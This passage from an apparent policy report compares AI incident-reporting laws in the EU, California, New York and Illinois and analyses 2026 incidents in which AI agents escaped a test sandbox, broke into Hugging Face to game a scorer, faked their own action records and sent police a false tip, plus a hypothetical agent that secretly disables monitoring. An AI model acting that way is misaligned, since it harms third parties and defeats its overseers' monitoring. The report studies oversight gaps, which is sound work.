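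The Act already lists emergency dispatch as a high-risk use, but the amended Article 111 makes it hard to argue that incident reporting is already compulsory. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new start date in December 2027, "this Regulation" applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. "This Regulation" here means the whole Act except its bans on certain practices, so the limit also applies to the reporting duty in Article 73. Every dispatch program in use today falls under this rule because it was on the market before the start date.

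This exemption will outlast the postponement. If a provider sells one copy of a program in November 2027, it can keep selling that program for years without taking on the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include most emergency dispatch systems, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but a private lender's credit-scoring system has no final deadline.

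If the cardiac arrest happened in 2029 and a public ambulance service was using an unchanged program from 2026, Article 73 would not require anyone to report the death. The exemption also gives providers a reason to describe major redesigns as minor, or to avoid them even when they would make the system safer. Frequent software updates may limit this problem if authorities treat enough of them as significant.

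### The AI Office as a recipient of reports

The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is now solely responsible for supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from the same corporate group, as well as AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in either group will report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

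National authorities will still supervise systems that a company builds on its own model if they are part of regulated products or used in critical infrastructure, the courts, or certain law enforcement, border and financial work. Emergency dispatch isn't among these exceptions, so a large language model developer that sold its own call-ranking program would report the patient's death to the AI Office. A small company that built the same kind of program on that developer's model would report to the national authority.

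The ambulance service is a separate organisation, so it remains under national supervision in both cases. When the AI Office is in charge, the death is therefore recorded in two places, and somebody has to match the records. The AI Office must forward the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the patient died.

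The AI Office has strong powers to check what it receives. It can enter a company's premises, examine and copy its records, demand access to the AI system and order the company to keep data. It can also fine a company for breaking any provision of the Act that applies to it, which removes the doubt about penalties for late incident reports. Inspectors could use these powers to establish when a provider learned of a death, if the records still exist.

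### Whether the reports could show a trend

The six-month minimum for keeping logs makes comparisons over time difficult. Suppose the provider updates its program every spring and wants to know whether this year's version misses more cardiac arrests than last year's. The best test is to run the same calls through both versions. If the logs go back only six months, the provider can't use last winter's calls and may miss seasonal faults. Rejected borrowers and job applicants may also take more than six months to suspect discrimination, and the logs may be gone by then.

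The period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months. An authority could argue that a purpose involving life and death requires several years. The Act doesn't settle this, so authorities might disagree.

The reports will also be scattered across national authorities. If the same fault contributes to one death in each of twelve countries, each authority sees a single case that could easily be chance. Only someone with all twelve reports can see the pattern. The Commission should have them, because national authorities must notify it of every serious incident and the AI Office is part of it. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish how many reports it receives, and outsiders have no equivalent of the FDA's database to search for the pattern. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, which will reveal some cases but not the total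 number.

Even published totals would be misleading for the first few years, because the law will cover more systems over time. Suppose 100 public ambulance services each have two reportable deaths a year. In 2028, only ten use a program new enough to fall under the Act, so the authorities receive 20 reports. After August 2030 the Act covers all 100, so the authorities receive 200 reports a year, although the number of deaths hasn't changed. To allow for this, an analyst would need to know how many systems the reporting duty covered each year and how much people used them. Providers may collect these figures for their monitoring plans, but Article 73 doesn't require them in incident reports.

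### Deaths that go to other regulators

Where other EU laws already require incident reports, the AI Act often requires less reporting. If an AI system is a medical device, its provider reports deaths under the device rules and reports only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. This could apply to some triage software, depending on what its maker intends it to do. Article 73 does not cover AI in cars and aircraft. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the article's scope, but requires the Commission to add matching duties to the machinery rules by August 2028.

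A count of incidents reported under the AI Act will leave out deaths involving AI in operating theatres and cars. An EU-wide figure would have to combine reports from several reporting systems, and each system would have to record whether AI was involved. The codes used for medical device reports often don't record this.

The draft guidance may also create a gap. Under it, the AI Act would require providers of AI in critical infrastructure to report only breaches of fundamental rights, on the assumption that EU laws on cybersecurity and essential services already require equivalent reporting. But those laws mainly cover disrupted services and compromised data. Suppose an AI system that sets motorway speed limits fails to slow traffic approaching a queue, and a driver dies. The road stays open and no data is compromised. Those laws might not require the provider to report the death, and under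 the draft guidance the AI Act would not require it either.

The Commission could close this gap in the final version by reducing the AI Act reporting duty only where another law requires a report of the same event. The draft exemption also greatly narrows the use of the two-day deadline for reporting infrastructure disruption, because it exempts many of the systems most likely to cause such disruption.

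### The case for asking for less

There are good reasons for much of this restraint. An authority that received a report of every misclassification would spend its time reading reports that required no action, which is the reason the draft guidance gives for focusing on serious incidents. If a device maker had to report the same death to two authorities, it would do twice the work, and anyone adding up the reports might count the death twice.

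The postponement also has a practical justification. The Omnibus cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities, and Digital Watch reported in early 2026 that several member states had still not chosen theirs. Incident reports can't protect anyone without an authority to receive them, but this justifies a short delay better than an indefinite exemption for unchanged systems.

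Short retention periods protect privacy. Logs of emergency calls describe people's illnesses, and sometimes violence at home. If ambulance services kept them for ten years, a single data breach could expose far more people. Services could reduce the risk by keeping only the program's inputs, output and version for longer, without names or audio, though a detailed medical history can identify someone even without a name.

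The Commission also designed the reports for purposes other than statistics, which its draft lists as early warning, accountability, prompt correction and public trust. One detailed report can be enough to get a dangerous program withdrawn, even without a known rate of harm. But early warning often depends on noticing that several cases are alike.

The lack of published totals is the hardest part to defend. The Commission will already have the reports, and an annual count by type of system and harm would not identify any patient. Small counts might identify a particular company, but the Commission could combine categories to avoid that.

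### Vietnam, South Korea and China

Few countries outside the EU and the United States have a comparable duty. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, seems to come closest. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities, and deployers and users must also record and report the incident. Mengesha and colleagues did not include Vietnam among the places with AI-specific reporting laws, so they may have used a stricter test or missed it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and operators of "high-impact" AI to manage its risks, but it has no deadlines like Article 73's for reporting individual harms. China requires network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, and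 its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content they discover. Neither rule clearly covers a program that ranks a dying patient too low while working normally.

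## Reporting laws for the most capable AI models

Rules based on use work poorly for the large language model that a product is built on. The same model may rank calls for an ambulance service and write code for a bank, and its developer may know about neither. Some dangers, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, also depend on what the model can do, regardless of who is using it. California, New York, Illinois and the EU therefore require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents, however the model was being used.

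Most of these laws are new. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California passed its law that September, and New York and Illinois followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, the EU first wrote its AI Act for systems with a specific purpose and added rules for models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

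### Whom the laws cover

The three states use nearly identical definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer", and a large one if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

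Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to. Deployers don't have to report incidents under these laws. If a bank's AI agent causes harm, the bank doesn't have to tell the state or the developer, so the developer may never learn of it.

Computing power is easy to define but only a rough guide to danger. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad threshold burdens fairly harmless models. A narrow threshold misses dangerous ones. LawAI expects more efficient training to produce models that outperform today's best with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The EU's rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act, as adopted in 2024,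 presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) questions the focus on developers, arguing that managing risks in the industries that use AI is just as important and that frontier developers can't do it alone.

### California's four triggers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires reports of "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

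1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

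A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
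- evading the control of its developer or user

The first and third triggers always require a death or injury. The second can be met by a large enough property loss instead. SB 53 counts intangible property, so an autonomous theft of $2 billion in digital assets could qualify, though a fall in a company's share price wouldn't. The fourth trigger requires no harm, so it is the only one that can cover a near miss.

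The second trigger is also ambiguous. Suppose a model helps someone make a weapon that kills ten people. A catastrophic risk has arguably materialised, but far fewer than 50 people have died. LawAI reads the trigger as requiring the full scale of harm. On that reading, the developer wouldn't have to report the ten deaths under this trigger.

### What a developer has to report

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

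The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If thieves steal a model's weights and the developer learns that the thieves are about to use them in an attack, SB 53 may not require the developer to warn anyone, because the theft hasn't injured anybody yet. Other laws might require a warning, and most companies would presumably call the police anyway.

A report has to contain four items:

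- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a frontier model

The list leaves out the model's name and version, the cause, and how much people were using the model. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they don't have to. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

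Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They can reveal a danger before it causes an incident, but developers that do fewer assessments will report less.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Reviewing them could help it find incidents that a developer failed to report.

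SB 53 also protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't retaliate against them for going to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. Like aviation's confidential reporting, these rules protect the person who reports, but the company can still be fined.

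### Confidentiality, penalties and checks

The public can't obtain incident reports through California's public records law. The Legislature exempted them because it believed releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share the reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. According to LawAI, they have no similar authority to share them with other developers whose models might have the same fault. In aviation, NASA sends anonymous alerts for this purpose.

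From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies can train the most capable models, so even a brief description of an incident might identify the company involved. Cal OES may therefore decide to publish little beyond totals.

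A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company big enough to face the fine. The law sets no minimum fine, and only the Attorney General can sue.

As with Tesla's late crash reports, an inspector would usually need the developer's own records to prove that a report missed the deadline. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but it has no such rule for incident logs.

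### How New York, Illinois and the EU compare

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was amended in March 2026. Illinois's governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and use California's four triggers almost word for word.

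In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act covers developers of models with systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can comply, including deadlines described in TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four | "Serious incidents", which the Commission reads to include serious cybersecurity breaches |
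| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm |
| If the incident poses an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate limit in Article 55 |
| Recipient | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
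| Publication | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | Anonymised annual summary from 2029 | Article 55 requires none |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three state laws and supports their general approach. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

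The states' reporting periods differ in both length and starting point. Suppose a developer notices odd behaviour on 1 March, has enough evidence on 3 March to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and confirms it on 20 March. The report would be due by 6 March in New York and Illinois. In California, it would be due by 18 March if "discovering" an incident means having good reason to believe it occurred, or by 4 April if it means being sure.

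New York's office can also make rules and may consider requiring more information after an incident, so it could address the reports' lack of detail without a new law. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. That limit may help the Act survive a claim that it interferes with trade between states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

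Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. New York dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiation. The Illinois audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies describe how they manage catastrophic risk. Incident reporting is in a different section, so an auditor could check that a company followed its own process for identifying incidents without checking that it reported them to the state. Yet Illinois will accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own only if that rule requires audits of incident reporting.

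California can also accept a federal substitute, even one that doesn't require reports to California. Reports to Cal OES could then fall sharply without any change in the number of incidents. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send it copies of their federal reports.

### The EU's borrowed definition

Article 55 uses the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which the EU wrote for AI systems such as triage software. The definition covers a single death, so on this point it is far broader than the state laws. But its other categories don't fit model developers well. LawAI notes that "serious harm to property" appears to mean harm to physical objects, which would exclude many cyberattacks.

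The European Commission has tried to fill this gap. Its guidelines and the Code of Practice treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. One example in the guidelines is "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights, in which a person or the model itself copies them out of a secure environment. Neither document binds the courts, but the Commission enforces these rules and has explained how it will interpret them.

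The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, so it is less certain whether a developer has to report an incident involving a model it uses only internally, such as the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The state laws expressly cover internal use, and California's report form must include a question about it.

Reporting an incident to the EU isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. This protects developers less than aviation's safe harbour does, because the Commission could still fine them for what the report reveals.

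### Three test cases

If hackers steal a frontier model's weights but nobody is killed or injured, none of the three state laws requires a report. The second trigger doesn't apply, even if the weights are worth billions, because it requires the model itself to be doing something dangerous. If the thieves use the model to injure somebody two years later, the developer must report the theft then, when much of the evidence may be gone. The Code of Practice would require a report within five days if the breach is serious.

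The part of California's SB 53 that protects employees defines "critical safety incident" more broadly than the reporting rules do, so that it also covers a theft of model weights that causes only property loss. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects but doesn't expand what developers have to report.

**An agent that disables monitoring.** An engineer asks an AI agent to speed up a slow internal system. The agent switches off a program that the developer uses to monitor its agents, then tells the engineer that everything is still running. No one is harmed. Only the fourth state trigger might require a report. The developer would have to decide whether the agent used deception to subvert the monitoring and whether this showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and two honest companies could reach different answers.

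If the agent had openly said what it switched off, there would have been no deception and so no duty to report, even though the monitoring would still have been off. Switching off a customer's own monitoring wouldn't trigger the duty either, because the trigger covers only the developer's controls. TNW points out that the EU's Code has no obvious deadline for reporting unintended behaviour without a concrete consequence.

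Suppose a man takes his own life after weeks of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged him to. The state laws probably wouldn't require a report. The developer would deny having lost control of the chatbot because it was answering its user as usual, though the laws don't define "loss of control". Even 60 such deaths would probably not meet the catastrophic-risk trigger, because they would be separate incidents and the chatbot would not have done anything the laws list under catastrophic risk. In the EU, the death could be reportable even if the model led to it only indirectly, but someone would have to establish that link.

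| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no injury | No report | Report, if the breach is serious |
| Agent disables monitoring | Depends on the developer's judgement | Probably no report |
| Chatbot linked to one death | Probably no report | Report, if the model led to the death |

### Few serious reports, or enough to see a trend

The case for narrow triggers is much the same as in the EU. A state office that received a report of every small rule violation by an agent could overlook a serious one. The California Legislature wanted to alert the public to serious risks without burdening smaller companies. Its approach follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the Governor had commissioned. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this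 approach as letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose evidence, and giving government bodies the means to verify it.

The objection is that such rare events can't show a trend. Suppose the triggers produce two reports in an average year, and the underlying rate then doubles to four. Any later year would still have a 24% chance of producing two reports or fewer, which would look no worse than before. An analyst would need roughly ten years of counts at each rate for about an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Even if developers report every incident, a year without reports is compatible, by the rule of three, with a long-run average of up to three incidents a year.

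Combining the states' summaries wouldn't help much, because a developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York and Illinois, and readers couldn't tell whether three anonymised summaries described one incident or three. The summaries also don't have to include any measure of exposure, such as how many hours agents worked.

Narrow triggers would be easier to defend if each report were detailed. A developer that files one report every few years could reasonably spend weeks on it. California requires few reports and little information in each. Singer and colleagues, who support the law's approach, say California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

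### What California has done so far

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but many practical questions remain. In a November report, Singer and colleagues wrote that the choices that would shape the law's implementation for years included how to triage incident information. One of the report's writers has since joined Cal OES, and another has joined Anthropic.

Cal OES's first annual summary is due in January 2027, when the Attorney General must also start producing a separate summary of employee reports. If employees report many more incidents than developers do, that would suggest developers are underreporting, although anonymised totals might not show whether both groups are describing the same events.

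California is already considering changes to what developers must report. According to LawAI, Executive Order N-9-26 directs the Government Operations Agency, in consultation with Cal OES, to recommend amendments, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers events like the Hugging Face break-in. If the Legislature adopts a broader definition, Cal OES could keep yearly counts comparable by also publishing how many incidents would have met the original definition.

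## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the rules meant to catch them

The change California is considering responds to a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. An agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself to complete a task, such as running commands or visiting websites. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. It had told them to solve hacking exercises inside a sealed test environment, and nobody had told them to attack a real company.

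### Who found the breach and who heard about it

The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but some agents got around both restrictions. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices disallowed internet access and an agent using an improvised message board |
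| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity. On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shuts the service down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
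| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that are attacking its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, with help from AI that sifts its security alerts, and reported it to law enforcement. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent system had run the attack from start to finish, but that it didn't know which model the system used.

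OpenAI didn't know either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. The victim of such an attack can report the damage, but may need the developer's records to learn whose model did it.

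OpenAI later found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the breach. One belonged to a customer of Modal Labs, an AI cloud company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. One of its teams had seen agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

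### What METR could and could not establish

OpenAI invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

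About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some of those that joined had noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

METR also concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI (2026) had written in its first public statement that they did it to get the test's solutions. Attacking another company did not raise their scores. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it.

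METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test contributed. They left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and how well OpenAI had investigated it. The investigation therefore can't explain why OpenAI let the test continue on 27 June. It also didn't cover whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.

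Even within those seven questions, the evidence had gaps:

- The agents had experimented with faking the records of their own actions. Over 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the ones METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out that an agent had deleted or altered records without leaving a trace.
- OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the researchers couldn't run it to see if it would behave the same way again.
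- The transcripts were too long to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Agents running on that same model had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that it lied in its analysis but wasn't confident of detecting it if it had.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also acknowledged that, while drafting the report, it had considered whether it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access, like the NTSB in aviation, wouldn't need an invitation.

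### Why California received no report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

Most of the law's triggers clearly don't fit the breach. Nobody was killed or injured, nobody stole a model's weights, and no account of the breach suggests a billion dollars of damage. The trigger for deceiving the developer comes closest, because it requires no injury. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, though KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* argues that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

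The agents' experiments with faked records could count as deception. But the agents seem to have been trying to fool the test's scorer rather than OpenAI's security staff, and the trigger also requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. Cal OES's conclusion is defensible, but others are possible. Legislators heard the state's answer 16 days before METR published its findings about the faked records, which are the best evidence against that answer.

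State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, which the Governor vetoed in 2024, but since the breach they have called for strengthening SB 53.

California also sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Under Cal OES's interpretation, the state's own reporting law didn't require anyone to report the attack. The lawsuit could give the state access to internal records that METR never examined, including those on what OpenAI knew in May and June.

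### Whether OpenAI had to tell the EU

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach, as Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. On 31 July, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public, according to the unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If so, OpenAI met the five-day deadline, counting from 20 July, that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

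Bastians and Herbosch argue that the breach was reportable under the AI Act. The agents had gained deep access to another company's working systems, which fits the Commission's view that serious cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents. The incident also went beyond an internal model, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market at the time, copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

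Other lawyers doubt that the Act applied. Some argue that its research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The breach is also hard to fit into the Act's list of serious harms, especially if "harm to property" means damage to physical objects.

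The case for a duty to report is stronger here because a commercial model took part. If the prototype had acted alone, a developer could more easily have argued that the Act didn't cover it. Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

A similar dispute concerns a German wiki that thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly took over in May. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the takeover caused none of the harms on the Act's list. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission would say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as required.

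Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another case, the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. A count of formal reports would therefore include the takeover of a disused wiki but omit RubyGems, regardless of which was more serious.

### The EU's enquiries

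On 2 August, nearly three weeks after the breach, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents and impose fines. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had 36 people.

By mid-October the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The request to Anthropic followed an incident in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, so its questions went further than METR's investigation.

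In early December the European Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Three separate delays

The public learned about OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach within ten days. Two other cases took much longer.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

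While Anthropic was testing one of its models in July, the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

| Incident | Event | Developer detects it | Affected organisation hears | Public hears |
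|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Medicare portal | June | Unclear | September | By 19 October |
| False police tip | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

Most reporting deadlines limit only the time between detection and notice. In the police case, notice probably came a week or two after detection, which itself took around two months. If Anthropic had been required to report within 72 hours of detection, the police might have heard a week earlier, but detection would have taken just as long.

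The Medicare dates don't show whether the delay was in detecting the breach or in reporting it. If OpenAI discovered the breach in June and waited until September to report it, a deadline would have helped a great deal, but if it discovered the breach in September, it needed better monitoring. An authority can tell which happened only if the report gives the dates of both the event and its detection. An inspector can check the detection date against internal alerts and messages.

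The result also depends on which event the count starts from. OpenAI took nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face to realise that its agents were responsible, and it told Hugging Face the same day. But its staff had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI notified Hugging Face. Counting from that earlier activity, detection was almost immediate but notification was slow. The shorter count is fairer for judging when OpenAI should have warned Hugging Face, since nobody could have known in May that the company would be attacked, while the longer count is better for judging how OpenAI handled the warning signs it had.

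Faster detection requires monitoring. OpenAI used AI to monitor the written reasoning of agents in much of its other work, but not in these tests. When it later ran its current monitoring system on the old records, it concluded that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires such monitoring when its more capable models use tools in tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

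A deadline that starts at detection can also discourage monitoring, because a company can avoid having to report by never looking at its records. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to review their agents' activity at fixed intervals.

### Whether agent break-ins are becoming more common

After July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in quick succession cases in which their agents had entered other organisations' systems. Some of the events were older, so the disclosures don't show that agents began misbehaving more often in the summer. The German wiki takeover happened in May but became public in September. Another Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August, which the company disclosed in October. As with Tesla's late crash reports, anyone measuring a trend has to use the date of each event.

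The companies were also searching harder. After the breach, OpenAI searched millions of past records of its models' training and tests, using monitors it had improved with hindsight. A developer that reviews more records will find more incidents even if its agents behave no differently.

OpenAI found in its search that severe cases of unauthorised communication between agents became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach, as did attempts to probe hidden files and system settings. Because these are rates measured with the same tool throughout, they come much closer to longitudinal monitoring than a count of disclosures does. But they cover one training run at one company, and the misbehaviour they measure mostly harmed nobody. An outsider would need the same records to repeat the analysis.

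### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups: the system itself, including its training; the context, such as the instructions and information the agent receives; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request.

The Hugging Face breach involved all three. OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts to cheat by probing computer systems. The context included 198 exercises, out of the test's 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on their message board came from that group. The agents' reasoning contained the mistaken belief about the scorer. An investigator who looked only at the commands the agents ran would have seen a break-in and probably guessed the wrong motive, as OpenAI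 seems to have done in its first statement.

To separate such causes, Ezell and co-authors recommend three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What investigators had after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The agent's instructions, reasoning and actions | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps and without exact times for individual actions |
| System documentation and access | Which model ran, how the developer trained it, which safeguards were on, and whether the behaviour recurs | Interviews with nine OpenAI researchers, but no access to the main model |
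| Tool information | What the agent could reach through other software, and what that software did | A copy of the message board, made on 20 July |

The missing times matter because investigators have to work out which agent influenced which. METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI had recovered.

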